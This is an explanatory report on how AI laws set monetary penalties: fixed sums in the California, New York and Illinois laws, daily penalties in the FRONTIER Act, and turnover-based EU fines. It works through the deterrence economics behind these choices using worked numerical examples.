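# Choosing the base for AI penalties: revenue, compute cost, or harm caused

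## What a penalty base is, and which ones AI laws use

A penalty base is the quantity used to calculate how much a company must pay the state for breaking a law. For an AI developer, the base could be its revenue, its spending on computing power, or the harm it caused. A law can also fix the amount in advance. The European Union and three American states include monetary penalties in their AI laws. The American laws focus on frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models.

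The usual worry behind these laws is that frontier developers will underinvest in safety, given the risk their models pose to other people, by testing, securing or monitoring the models too little or releasing them too soon. A developer pays the whole cost of a precaution, while much of the benefit goes to people outside the company. If a penalty is large and likely enough, it gives the developer its own reason to spend the money.

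### The parts of a penalty

For most penalties on companies, the law sets a base and a rate, which is the percentage or multiple applied to that base. The result is multiplied by the number of violations. The total can't fall below a floor or exceed a cap.

A hypothetical law might fine a developer 2% of its annual revenue for each violation, with a floor of $500,000 and a cap of $15 million on the total fine. A developer with $400 million in revenue would owe $8 million for each violation. Two violations would bring the total to $16 million, which the cap would reduce to $15 million. A start-up with $10 million in revenue would owe $400,000 for two violations, which the floor would raise to $500,000.

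Because of the cap, the larger developer pays $7 million for its second violation instead of $8 million, and it would pay nothing more for a third. If a court treated the two failures as a single violation, the fine would drop from $15 million to $8 million.

A law that fixes a sum doesn't apply a percentage to a base such as revenue. The statute names an amount per violation, nearly always a maximum, and a court picks a figure at or below it. The total then depends on the number of violations.

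### Who pays, and how much

A coverage threshold determines which developers a law applies to. Legislators often define these thresholds by revenue or computing power, which could also serve as penalty bases, so it's easy to confuse a threshold with a penalty base.

Under California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, a developer's revenue determines whether it can owe a civil penalty but does not affect the maximum. According to Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*, the law covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computational operations. Its heavier duties and civil penalties apply only to "large frontier developers", whose gross revenue, together with that of their affiliates, exceeds $500 million. If three developers of such models had revenues of $490 million, $510 million and $50 billion, the first would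 face none of these penalties, and the other two would face the same maximum of $1 million per violation.

A federal bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), sets more elaborate thresholds. It starts from the same 10^26 operations and adds two higher tiers. A "large" frontier developer has had more than $50 million in gross revenue and at least $1 billion in AI-related development spending over the preceding 36 months. For a "very large" developer, the figures are $5 billion and $10 billion. In the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), Rep. Scott Franklin, one of the sponsors, praised the bill for "tying coverage to substantial AI research and development investments". A developer in a higher tier has more duties, and therefore more ways to commit a violation, but the penalty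 for breaking an ordinary duty is the same in every tier.

Only developers close to a threshold have a reason to manage their accounts around it. But every covered developer has a reason to make a penalty base look smaller, because each extra dollar of revenue or compute cost adds to the fine.

### The sums in American law

All three states with frontier AI laws set their penalties in dollars. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes these laws as covering transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, so the penalties apply when a developer fails to publish, report or carry out what the law requires, even if no one is harmed.

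California acted first, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025. The law took effect on 1 January 2026. It lets the state's Attorney General sue a large frontier developer that fails to publish a required document, report a safety incident, or comply with its own frontier AI framework, which is its published protocol for managing catastrophic risk. The penalty is up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. California is still deciding how to implement the law, and in *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi (2026) expects those choices to matter well beyond the state.

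New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, set maximum penalties of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act that December on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. The amendment, Senate Bill S8828, cut the maximums to $1 million and $3 million. The original Act applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing to train frontier models, but the amended Act reserves its fuller duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual gross revenue, as in California.

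Lawyers explain New York's large cut to the penalty as an effort to align with California. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* presents both changes this way and predicts that they will ease compliance for large developers that operate in several states. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, Hochul reportedly preferred a flat $1 million, which would have matched California. The $3 million for repeat violations appears to be what remains of the legislature's position.

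The timing probably mattered too. Eight days before the signing, President Trump issued an executive order directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that hindered a "minimally burdensome national standard", and a New York law far stricter than California's would have been an obvious target. Hochul's signing memo calls the agreed changes "certain clarifications" and does not mention the fines. None of these reasons concerns deterrence, and neither law firm reports an argument that $1 million is enough to change what a frontier developer spends on safety.

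The new threshold changed which developers face the fuller duties. A laboratory that has spent $2 billion on training but sells almost nothing was a large developer under the old test and is not one under the new test. The change did not affect the size of the fine, because both versions set it as a dollar amount. New York had used compute cost only to decide which developers the fuller duties covered, not as a penalty base.

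Illinois then adopted New York's reduced figures. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, in early July 2026. Only the state's Attorney General can enforce it, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, again depending on severity (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). The law also requires an annual audit by an independent third party, which the other two states' laws do not. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) lists failure to have the audit done as a violation, alongside failure to publish a document or report an incident.

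As of December 2026, only California's penalties are in force. New York's Act and the Illinois law both take effect on 1 January 2027, though the Illinois law's framework and audit duties do not begin until 2028.

The federal bill uses the same $1 million and gets very different results from it. Its penalty clauses have three levels:

- A developer that breaks the bill's rules on transparency, reporting, audits or outside verification owes up to $1 million per violation, and each day on which the violation continues counts as a separate violation.
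- A large developer that operates a frontier model without a current disclosure statement on file owes $10,000 for each day. This is an exact amount and not a maximum.
- The Secretary of Commerce could issue an emergency order suspending or restricting a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. Anyone bound by the order who violates it owes up to $10 million per violation, again with each day counted separately. Wilful violation is also a crime, with a fine of up to $1 million and up to ten years in prison.

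Sponsors introduced the bill, H.R. 9925, on 23 July 2026 (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). It remains a proposal. In late August, Rep. Suhas Subramanyam, a cosponsor, was still pushing for a September markup, the session at which a committee amends a bill and votes on it (Kelley, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, 2026). Committees had cleared eleven AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor as of 17 September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

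If the bill passed, its penalty amounts would largely replace the states' own. It would bar states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose new substantive obligations on AI developers for catastrophic-risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* names SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 as examples of the laws this clause targets. State attorneys general could still sue, but they would seek the federal penalty.

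A newer federal proposal takes the opposite approach to the states. Reps. Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline of a SAFE AI Act on 19 November 2026, which Jacobs described as a floor that states could build on. She promised "civil penalties for violations" and emergency powers to stop dangerous models. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) does not specify the amount or base of those penalties, and the sponsors are still taking advice on the text.

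### What a fixed sum does well and badly

A fixed sum is easy to enforce because the Attorney General has to prove only that a violation happened, not whose revenue counts, what a training run cost or how much harm followed. For a late incident report, this mostly means proving dates, since California allows 15 days from discovery and the other two states and the federal bill allow 72 hours. The developer also cannot lower the maximum by moving income to a subsidiary. A fixed sum can also punish violations that may not have harmed anyone yet, such as never publishing a safety framework, for which a penalty based on harm could be zero.

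The three state laws make the penalty depend on severity, so the parties can still dispute how far below the maximum it should be for a given failure. The FRONTIER Act lists no factors for choosing an amount below its maximum, so that choice is left to the court.

The weakness is that the sum does not grow with the developer's size. For a company right at the $500 million threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue. For a company with $50 billion in revenue, it is 0.002%, or about ten and a half minutes of sales. The $1 million is also a thousandth of the $1 billion in property damage at which the state laws' definition of catastrophic risk begins, though a developer that did such damage would also face lawsuits from its victims.

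The penalty amounts also don't keep up with the industry's growth. The FRONTIER Act would let a Commerce Department official raise the coverage thresholds to reflect inflation and the changing cost of training models, but it would not let that official raise the penalties. General federal law provides for adjusting civil penalties for inflation, but inflation accounts for only a small part of the growth in these companies' budgets.

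Small developers face the opposite mismatch. Under the federal bill, a single violation that lasts a year would cost up to $365 million. A developer just over the threshold for the "large" tier might average about $17 million in annual revenue, so the fine would be about 22 times that and could bankrupt it. The same fine would be about 22% of annual revenue for a developer just over the revenue threshold for the "very large" tier, and about 0.7% for the $50 billion company.

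### Counting violations and days

Once a law fixes the sum per violation, the total penalty depends mostly on how many violations the authorities can count. The FRONTIER Act partly settles this by making each day a separate violation. Gluck and Latham & Watkins describe no such rule for the main penalties in the state laws. Under those laws, if a developer ignores its own safety framework for a year, "per violation" could mean one violation for the whole episode or one for each model affected.

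The word "subsequent" is also ambiguous in the New York and Illinois laws. Suppose the Attorney General proves four violations in a single lawsuit. If "subsequent" means later than the first violation, the maximum is $1 million plus three times $3 million, or $10 million. If it means committed after an earlier penalty, the maximum is four times $1 million, or $4 million.

Two invented cases show how much difference this makes. In one, a developer files a single incident report 30 days late. In the other, a developer with four models in service spends a full year without doing testing that it promised for each model in its framework. The table gives the maximum penalty for a developer with no earlier violations, using the broader reading of "subsequent".

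| Counting rule | Report 30 days late | Year-long failure, counted as one violation | Year-long failure, counted once per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million per violation (SB 53) | $1 million | $1 million | $4 million |
| $1 million for the first, $3 million for later ones (RAISE, SB 315) | $1 million | $1 million | $10 million |
| $1 million per violation per day (FRONTIER Act) | $30 million | $365 million | $1.46 billion |

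The penalty for the year-long failure ranges from $1 million to $1.46 billion, though each figure starts from the same stated amount of $1 million. The dispute in Albany over whether the maximum should be $10 million or $1 million seems fairly small by comparison. New York's original maximum for a first violation was ten times the present one, but the federal bill's daily penalties would exceed it on the eleventh day.

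Daily counting gives a developer that discovers a failure a strong reason to fix it today instead of next month. But the length of a violation doesn't always reflect how dangerous it is. A developer could owe $30 million for reporting a minor incident late, even if the report is accurate. A developer that deployed a hazardous model using a knowingly false safety report, and corrected the report the next day, might owe only $1 million or $2 million for the false statement.

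The smaller daily penalties suit the duties they enforce. New York charges a large developer $1,000 for each day it operates a frontier model without a current disclosure statement, or $365,000 over a year. The FRONTIER Act's $10,000 a day would come to $3.65 million. Filing a statement of ownership and contact details costs very little, so even New York's penalty should be enough to make developers file.

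Among the fixed penalties, those for breaching an emergency order are large enough that the largest developers would notice them. A developer that defied a provisional order for the maximum 45 days would risk $450 million. Defying a final order for its full 90 days would risk another $900 million, and the Secretary could renew the order.

The number of violations also depends on how many states' laws apply. From 2027, a large developer that fails to report one serious incident could break the California, New York and Illinois laws at once. The combined maximum penalty would be $3 million if it had no earlier violations in any of the three states.

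Outside the fixed-sum group, legislators have tried or adopted other bases, and the ordinary law of damages supplies one more.

| Penalty base | Where it applies | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed sum per violation | California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, Illinois's SB 315 | Enacted; only California's in force before 2027 |
| Fixed sum per violation per day | FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Federal bill |
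| Revenue | EU AI Act | Enacted |
| Compute cost | California's SB 1047 | Vetoed |
| Harm caused | Tort law, through damages | Existing general law |

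## How the size of a penalty changes spending on safety

Whatever its base, a penalty changes what a developer spends on safety only if the developer expects a violation to cost more than it brings in. Economists have studied this calculation since the 1960s. In *Crime and Punishment*, first published in 1968, Becker (1974) argued that people offend when they expect more from the offence than from any other use of their time and money, and dropped the idea that lawbreakers have unusual motives. A government can change what people expect from an offence by altering the chance or size of the punishment.

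For a company, let G be the gain from the violation, including any cost it avoids. Let F be the penalty, and let p be the detection probability, the chance that the authorities find the violation and penalise it. The expected penalty is p times F. In the model that Polinsky and Shavell (2005), in *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law*, set out, the company commits the violation only if G is greater than pF. It complies when pF is at least G, so the smallest penalty that works is:

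F = G/p

Suppose a law requires a developer to run a $50 million safety programme before it releases a model, and the authorities have a 0.2 chance of finding and penalising a breach. If the penalty is $50 million, a developer that skips the programme can expect to pay $10 million, which leaves it $40 million ahead on average. The penalty would have to be $250 million for the expected penalty to equal the saving. At the same odds, the $1 million maximum in California's law is an expected cost of $200,000.

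The programme is worth its cost. It would remove a 5% chance of an accident that does $2 billion of damage to people outside the company, so its expected benefit is $100 million, none of which goes to the developer.

To set the penalty at $250 million, the authorities have to know how much the developer saves by skipping the programme. Polinsky and Shavell recommend dividing the harm by the probability of detection instead, which doesn't require this information. Skipping the programme causes an expected $100 million of harm, so the penalty would be $500 million. The developer's expected penalty then equals the expected harm, and it runs the programme if the cost is below $100 million. Another developer whose programme would cost $120 million would skip it and risk the penalty. The theory counts this as the right outcome because the programme would cost more than the harm it prevents.

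### Raising the penalty or raising the odds

The two parts of the expected penalty can substitute for each other. In the example, a penalty of $100 million would be enough if p were 0.5, but it would take $5 billion if p were 0.01. Inspectors and auditors cost money, while raising the fine in a statute costs almost nothing, so Becker saw an obvious temptation to keep p low and make F very large. The simplest version of the theory implies that the fine should equal everything the violator owns. Polinsky and Shavell note that many scholars have called this result unrealistic.

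Raising F can lower p. Polinsky and Shavell cite work suggesting that heavy sanctions make juries less willing to convict and lead violators to put more effort into avoiding detection. If a $250 million penalty led the developer to hide its testing records and p fell to 0.1, the penalty would need to be $500 million. The developer may also be unable to pay, which is an especially serious problem for damages.

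A penalty's effect also depends on attitudes to risk. Becker reported evidence that, for serious crimes, the chance of conviction usually had more effect than the severity of the sentence. In the model, this implies that offenders like risk. For companies, Bageri, Katsoulacos and Spagnolo (2013), in *The Distortive Effects of Antitrust Fines Based on Revenue*, consider it natural to assume that managers care only about the expected fine. On that assumption, a 20% chance of a $250 million fine deters as much as a $50 million fine that is certain.

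Wrongly penalising developers that complied weakens deterrence, because complying no longer removes the risk of a penalty. If the authorities penalise 2% of developers that ran the programme, skipping it raises the chance of a penalty by 18 percentage points instead of 20. The required penalty then rises from $250 million to about $278 million.

Actual fines have tended to fall well short of these formulas. Polinsky and Shavell cite a 1989 study in which monetary sanctions on American corporations averaged 33% of the harm they had caused. That figure leaves out restitution, civil penalties and private lawsuits, so the companies paid more in total. Still, under the theory, sanctions should exceed 100% of the harm wherever some violators escape punishment.

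### Measuring the gain and measuring the harm

Polinsky and Shavell (1993) found in *Should Liability Be Based on the Harm to the Victim* that gain is an unreliable base for a penalty, because underestimating it even slightly can remove the deterrent entirely. A penalty based on the developer's gain still looks easier to calculate than one based on harm, since the cost of a safety programme appears in a budget, while the accident may never happen.

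Suppose the authorities think the developer saved $45 million when it saved $50 million, and so set the penalty at $225 million. The developer expects to pay $45 million, so it skips the programme and keeps an expected $5 million, while people outside the company bear an expected loss of $100 million. It would make the same choice if their expected loss were $1 billion. A harm-based penalty leaves more room for error. If the authorities put the expected harm at $60 million instead of $100 million, they would set the penalty at $300 million. The developer would then expect to pay $60 million, which is still more than it saves by skipping the programme.

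The 1993 paper includes a numerical example with a million people, whose gains and harms each range from $1 to $100. They know in advance what mistakes the authorities will make. When the authorities can be wrong by up to $1 about both quantities, social welfare (total gains minus total harms) falls by 32% if liability is based on gain and by less than 1% if it is based on harm. If errors in measuring harm can reach $25 while errors in measuring gain stay within $1, the losses are 35% and 4%.

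How far this applies to frontier AI depends on how badly the authorities might misjudge the harm. Polinsky and Shavell prove that harm is the better base when errors in measuring it are small enough. Nobody has decades of accident records for frontier models, so an estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. If the authorities thought the programme removed a 0.5% chance of the accident instead of 5%, the harm-based penalty would be $50 million, a fifth of what is needed.

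Polinsky and Shavell themselves suggest a simple fix for gain-based penalties, which is to add a margin to the estimated gain. In the example, adding 20% to the mistaken estimate of $45 million would bring the penalty to $270 million, and the developer would comply. Laws that charge a multiple of the gain work in a similar way.

A margin that small would not help if the developer paid only after an accident. With a 5% chance of the accident, a developer that had to hand back its $50 million saving afterwards would expect to lose $2.5 million, even if the authorities always caught it.

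### Paying for the violation or for the accident

Authorities can penalise a dangerous act itself or penalise it only if it causes harm. Polinsky and Shavell illustrate the choice with a company that stores chemicals in a substandard tank. The tank has a 10% chance of rupturing and doing $10 million of damage. If enforcement is certain, a $1 million fine for using the tank and a $10 million payment after a rupture give the company the same incentive.

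The fine for the act is smaller, so the company is more likely to be able to pay it, but a payment after the accident doesn't require anyone to estimate the risk beforehand. If enforcement were certain, the equivalent amounts for the AI developer would be $100 million for skipping the programme or $2 billion after the accident.

So far the developer has made a yes-or-no choice. In practice it also decides how much to spend, and here fines and damages have different effects. Let s be its spending on safety, and let a(s) be the probability of an accident, which falls as s rises, though each extra dollar reduces it by less than the one before. An accident does harm H. With attribution probability q, the victims can show that the developer was responsible, and it pays damages D. The developer chooses s to minimise its total expected cost:

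s + a(s)qD

An extra dollar of safety adds $1 to the first term and reduces the second by −a′(s)qD, where a′(s) is the change in accident probability per dollar (a negative number). The developer keeps spending until the two are equal:

−a′(s)qD = 1

For everyone together, the cost is s + a(s)H, which is lowest when −a′(s)H = 1. The two conditions match if qD equals H, or:

D = H/q

This is the same idea as dividing a fine by the detection probability. Polinsky and Shavell's model of precautions is equivalent, with the chance of enforcement in place of q. If courts award only compensation, so that D equals H, the developer behaves as if the accident would do less damage than it really would.

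Suppose a 5% chance of the $2 billion accident remains after the $50 million programme, the developer can buy two more rounds of safety work at $50 million each, and q is 0.4. Damages are then $2 billion divided by 0.4, or $5 billion.

| Safety spending | Accident risk it removes | Expected harm avoided | Expected damages avoided if D = $2 billion | Expected damages avoided if D = $5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
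| First $50 million (the programme) | 5 points | $100 million | $40 million | $100 million |
| Second $50 million | 3 points | $60 million | $24 million | $60 million |
| Third $50 million | 1 point | $20 million | $8 million | $20 million |

The first two rounds are worth their cost to society, but the third is not. If damages are $2 billion, the developer buys nothing, because even the programme would save it only $40 million. If damages are $5 billion, it buys only the first two rounds, as it should.

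If a $250 million fine for failing to run the programme replaces the damages, the developer runs the programme but has no reason to buy the second round, although that round would avoid $60 million of harm for $50 million. Once the developer has complied, the fine no longer depends on anything it does. Damages would still apply to whatever risk remains, including risks the rule-makers didn't think of. Polinsky and Shavell give the example of a factory whose regulator can check that it has installed a scrubber to reduce pollution, but not how well it cleans the scrubber. A fine for having no scrubber gives the factory no reason to clean the one it has installed.

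The same gap affects how many models a developer releases. Suppose a model still has a 2% chance of causing the accident after two rounds of safety work, and releasing it would do an expected $40 million of harm. If the model would earn $25 million after all other costs, a developer that faces only a fine for breaking rules would release it, but one that faces damages of $5 billion would not.

However, if the authorities measure compliance imprecisely, a developer may do more than the rule requires to avoid a mistaken penalty. Polinsky and Shavell find that this happens under fairly general conditions. But the extra spending goes on whatever makes the developer look compliant, which may not reduce the risk.

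### When skipping safety also saves time

The $50 million in the example covers only the cost of the programme. Safety work can also delay a release, and G then includes the extra profit the developer would earn by releasing earlier. Suppose the programme takes 90 days and the new model would earn $2 million of profit a day. If a rival's next model will make this one obsolete on a fixed date, the developer permanently loses 90 days of profit, or $180 million. G rises to $230 million, and the penalty has to reach $1.15 billion instead of $250 million. The delay would cost the developer much less if it only moved the same profits back by three months.

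With a harm-based fine of $500 million and p at 0.2, the developer would expect to pay $100 million and would skip the programme. That may be the right result if the new model would create $180 million of value that nobody would otherwise have had, because society would lose that value through the delay. But if most of the $180 million would come from customers who would otherwise have paid a rival, society loses little from the delay, and the fine is too small.

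### What each base stands in for

The theory uses gain, harm and probability, and most AI laws measure none of them directly. The available bases are substitutes of varying quality.

Revenue roughly indicates how much a developer gains from early release, because a developer with more customers usually earns more from each extra day on the market. But a safety programme can cost a large developer the same as a small one, so revenue is a poor guide to that cost. A fixed percentage of revenue equals $250 million at only one level of revenue. Bageri and colleagues, who study price-fixing cartels, argue that fines should be based on illegal profit or the loss to consumers, and they find it hard to see any logical foundation for using sales.

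Revenue also indicates how much a company can pay. Economists have long disagreed about whether ability to pay should affect the size of a fine. Jeremy Bentham, the English philosopher who stated much of this theory in the eighteenth century, wanted fines to take a set share of the offender's fortune. Becker argued that the best fine depends on the harm and the cost of enforcement, not the offender's wealth. Becker's argument is stronger if the aim is to make companies weigh the harm they do. But it assumes that the authorities can estimate the harm, and a legislature that doubts this has some reason to look for a base that grows with the company.

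Compute cost is a proxy for the scale of the model. Legislators already assume, when they set coverage thresholds, that models trained with more computing power are more capable and could do more damage. Compute cost can also be calculated before a model has brought in any revenue. But it reflects the size of the training run rather than the danger of the violation, so the base would be the same for a late report as for a skipped safety programme.

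Harm is the loss that the law is trying to prevent, so a penalty based on it needs no proxy. But harm takes longer to appear than revenue or compute cost. A fixed sum reflects none of the three unless the legislature chose it with them in mind.

### Races between developers

The gain from skipping safety may depend mostly on what rivals do. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) models this as a race between two developers, building on the baseline model in *To regulate or not* (2019). In each round, a developer either works safely, paying 1 unit to advance one step, or works unsafely, paying nothing to advance s steps, where the speed s is greater than 1. The two share a market worth 4 units a round, and the first to finish takes a prize of 10,000. A race lasts 100 rounds on average. An unsafe winner has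 some probability r of a disaster that wipes out all its earnings. Developers tend to copy whichever strategy has been earning more.

The prize is so large that almost nothing else affects the calculation. Two unsafe developers reach it s times as fast as two safe ones but keep it only with probability 1 − r, so developers as a group do better by working safely if r is greater than 1 − 1/s. But an unsafe developer always beats a safe one to the prize, and safe behaviour prevails without help only if r is greater than 1 − 1/(3s). If s is 1.5, these thresholds are 33% and 78%. When r is between the two thresholds, developers drift towards working unsafely even though they would all be better off working safely.

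Han and colleagues then let safe developers punish unsafe ones by slowing them down, which also slows the punisher somewhat. A safe developer might report a rival to the authorities or refuse to collaborate with it. In the middle range, punishment reduces unsafe work, and a strong enough sanction helps even when it slows the punisher as much as the target. Below 33%, effective punishment is harmful in the model because it suppresses fast work that would have left developers better off. Rewards for safe developers avoid that problem but are usually less effective in the middle range. Han and colleagues therefore favour rewards while the level of risk is unclear, and punishment when the risk is known early to be high.

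The warning about low risks deserves some caution because the model assumes that a disaster hurts only the developer that caused it, and "better off" refers only to developers' own payoffs. If outsiders were also harmed, unsafe work would stop being worthwhile at an r below 33%, and punishment would go too far in fewer cases.

Han and colleagues report that their findings hold even if the authorities sometimes catch unsafe developers and take everything they earned in that round. A round's earnings are tiny next to the prize. A fine based on this year's revenue could likewise fail to deter a developer that expects to dominate a much larger market later.

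Sanctions can also be narrower. *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (2022) compares punishing all unsafe developers with punishing only those that had voluntarily committed to safety. The narrower sanction greatly reduces unsafe work in the middle range of risk without suppressing it where the risk is low. California's penalty for developers that break their own safety frameworks partly resembles this, since each developer writes its own framework, although large developers must publish one.

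A recent experiment gives some reason to doubt that larger penalties always change behaviour in a race. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paired people in an AI race game. Unsafe choices brought faster progress and more money, but they also increased the risk of losing out at the end, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. That risk works much like an expected penalty that grows with each violation. Raising the maximum from 60% to 90% made no significant difference to how often people chose the unsafe option. They were more likely to choose it after their opponent had, and they also tended to choose it more when they were behind.

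The experiment tested individuals, not companies with lawyers and finance departments. The risk applied only to players who won or tied, so players who were losing had little to fear from it. A fine that also applied to losers might have worked better.

*Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), in which AI language models play the same game, lists the payoffs that determine how large such a fine would have to be. Against a safe opponent, a player earns 2.4 in a round by working unsafely and 1.0 by working safely. Against an unsafe opponent, the amounts are 2.0 and 0.6. Either way, a player gains 1.4 by working unsafely. With a detection probability of 0.2, the fine would have to be 7 for each unsafe round to offset that gain, nearly three times the most a player can earn in a round, before counting the prize for winning.

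Researchers have not settled which penalties would work best under these conditions. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), a review of this kind of modelling, lists among its open questions which regulatory arrangements best align companies' competitive goals with public safety.

### Penalties that are too high or too flat

If the rules are clear and the authorities make no mistakes, an enormous fine does no harm, because developers comply and never pay it. But if a compliant developer has a 2% chance of being wrongly penalized, its expected cost is $5 million for a $250 million penalty and $100 million for a $5 billion penalty. Facing the larger penalty, the developer might spend heavily on paperwork to protect itself, or decide not to release a useful model. Bageri and colleagues cite a 2012 model by Katsoulacos and Ulph in which companies can't tell whether the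 authorities will consider their conduct harmful, and the best fine is sometimes zero.

Damages can also be too high. If D is larger than H/q, the developer pays more than the harm it is likely to cause, and it may hold back models whose benefits exceed their risks.

A penalty can also be large enough overall and still give the wrong incentive at the margin. Suppose the safety programme has two halves that cost $25 million each, and the fine for leaving out any part of it is $250 million. A developer that has already missed the first half, perhaps because it ran out of time, faces the same fine whether or not it does the second, so it saves another $25 million by skipping that too. To prevent this, the penalty would have to be at least $125 million higher for skipping both halves than for skipping only the first.

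The solution, which economists call marginal deterrence, is to make penalties rise with the seriousness of the violation, so that someone who has decided to break the law still has a reason to do less damage. Polinsky and Shavell give the example of a polluter whose waste does $100 of harm per gallon. If the polluter's expected fine is $100 for one gallon and $500 for five, it has the right incentive for every gallon.

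The same principle applies when one audit can uncover many kinds of violation. If the detection probability is 0.2 for all of them, a late report that causes $1 million of expected harm should carry a $5 million penalty, and skipping the safety programme should carry a $500 million penalty. A single flat penalty for both will be too lenient for skipping the programme or too harsh for the late report.

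When the top penalty is limited, whether by a cap or by what the developer can pay, marginal deterrence requires lower penalties for lesser violations, and more developers may then commit them. Polinsky and Shavell show that some reduction is still worthwhile, because it leads some violators to commit a lesser offence instead of the worse one. The authorities can also widen the gap in expected penalties by looking harder for the most dangerous violations. Raising the probability of detecting falsified safety tests from 0.2 to 0.4 would double the expected penalty for falsifying them, with no change to the cap.

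## Revenue: how fines based on turnover are calculated

Unlike the three American states, the European Union measures its AI fines against revenue, which European law calls turnover. The idea comes from competition law, which has tied its cap on fines to turnover since 1962, and data protection law adopted it in 2018. Officials and judges in those two fields have spent years working out how to calculate a fine from a company's accounts, but the AI Act so far has a cap and no such method.

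### Competition fines, step by step

The European Commission, the EU's executive, fines companies that fix prices or abuse a dominant position. The governing regulation requires it to consider the gravity and duration of the violation and caps the fine at 10% of the company's turnover. The rest of the method comes from the Commission's own 2006 guidelines, which its *Fines for breaking EU Competition Law* (2021) summarises.

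The calculation starts from affected sales, meaning a company's sales of the products involved in the violation, usually in the last full year before the violation ended. Normally, only sales in the part of the European Economic Area where the violation took place count. The European Commission takes a percentage of those sales, up to 30% depending on how serious the violation was, and multiplies the result by the number of years the violation lasted. In cartel cases it then adds 15% to 25% of one year's affected sales, however short the cartel was. Lawyers call this addition the entry fee, and it is meant to deter companies from trying out a cartel.

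Next come adjustments for the company's own conduct, and finally the cap. If S is affected sales, g the gravity percentage, d the duration in years, e the entry fee percentage, a the net adjustment and T the company's total worldwide turnover, the fine is the smaller of:

(gd + e) × S × (1 + a) and 0.10 × T

Suppose a cartel member has €1 billion of affected sales and €5 billion of total turnover. The Commission sets gravity at 20%, the cartel lasted three years, and no adjustment is warranted.

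| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gravity | 20% of €1 billion | €200 million |
| Duration | €200 million × 3 years | €600 million |
| Entry fee | plus 20% of €1 billion | €800 million |
| Adjustments | none | €800 million |
| Cap | 10% of €5 billion | €500 million |

The company pays €500 million. The fine would have reached that amount after a year and a half, so the second half of the cartel added nothing to it. For a three-year cartel at these percentages, the cap lowers the fine of any company that makes more than 12.5% of its total sales in the affected market.

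The Commission uses a narrower range of percentages than the guidelines allow. Gentile, Reims and Petrov, in *Setting Fines in Antitrust Cases*, reviewed its decisions up to mid-2020 and found gravity percentages of 15% to 17% in most cartel cases. The highest was 25%, for a marine hose cartel whose members held 90% of a nearly worldwide market. For violations other than cartels, the Commission used only 2% to 11% and rarely added an entry fee.

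Adjustments vary more. Repeat offenders usually paid an extra 50% or 60%, but the chemicals company Akzo Nobel once paid an extra 100% because earlier fines had not changed its behaviour. Sony paid an extra 30% after staff refused to answer inspectors' questions and an employee shredded documents from a file labelled "Competitors Pricing". In the example above, a 50% increase for a repeat offence would raise the calculated fine to €1.2 billion but leave the actual fine at €500 million.

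The Commission applies discounts for cooperation after the cap. The first cartel member to hand over enough evidence can escape the fine entirely, and the next can get up to 50% off. For the company in the example, half off the capped fine leaves €250 million. If the Commission applied the discount before the cap, the company would owe €400 million and have less reason to confess.

The gravity percentages have some economic basis. The Commission cites a study of selected cartels from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, which found a median price increase of 15% to 20%. A fine of 15% to 17% of sales for each year of a cartel therefore recovers very roughly what its members overcharged. As the formula F = G/p implies, that is enough to deter cartels only if they are almost certain to be caught. The entry fee and customers' lawsuits add to the total, but a long-running cartel that is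 unlikely to be caught could still be profitable.

American courts start from a similar figure in price-fixing cases. The United States Sentencing Guidelines set the base fine at 20% of the volume of affected commerce over the whole life of the cartel. The drafters estimated the usual gain at 10% of the selling price and set the fine higher because buyers lose more than the cartel gains. On €3 billion of sales over three years, the base fine would be €600 million, the same as the European figure before the entry fee.

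The American 20% stays the same however serious the violation is. A court instead multiplies the base fine by a factor between 0.75 and 4 that reflects the company's culpability, such as whether senior managers took part. The main upper limit on the fine depends on the gain or loss from the violation, and there is no cap based on total turnover.

### Data protection fines

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has two tiers of fines. For breaches such as poor data security, the cap is €10 million or 2% of the company's worldwide turnover in the preceding year, whichever is higher. The cap rises to €20 million or 4% for using personal data without a legal basis or mishandling people's requests to see their data. In both tiers, the percentage sets the cap once turnover exceeds €500 million.

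National authorities impose these fines, and for years each chose the amount in its own way. The European Data Protection Board's *Guidelines 04/2022 on the calculation of administrative fines under the GDPR* (2023) gave them a common method. An authority first works out how many separate violations there are. It then picks a starting amount, adjusts it for aggravating and mitigating circumstances, checks it against the cap, and asks whether the result is effective, proportionate and dissuasive.

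Turnover does most of its work in the starting amount, which is a share of the cap:

- up to 10% of the cap for a violation of low seriousness
- 10% to 20% for medium seriousness
- 20% to 100% for high seriousness

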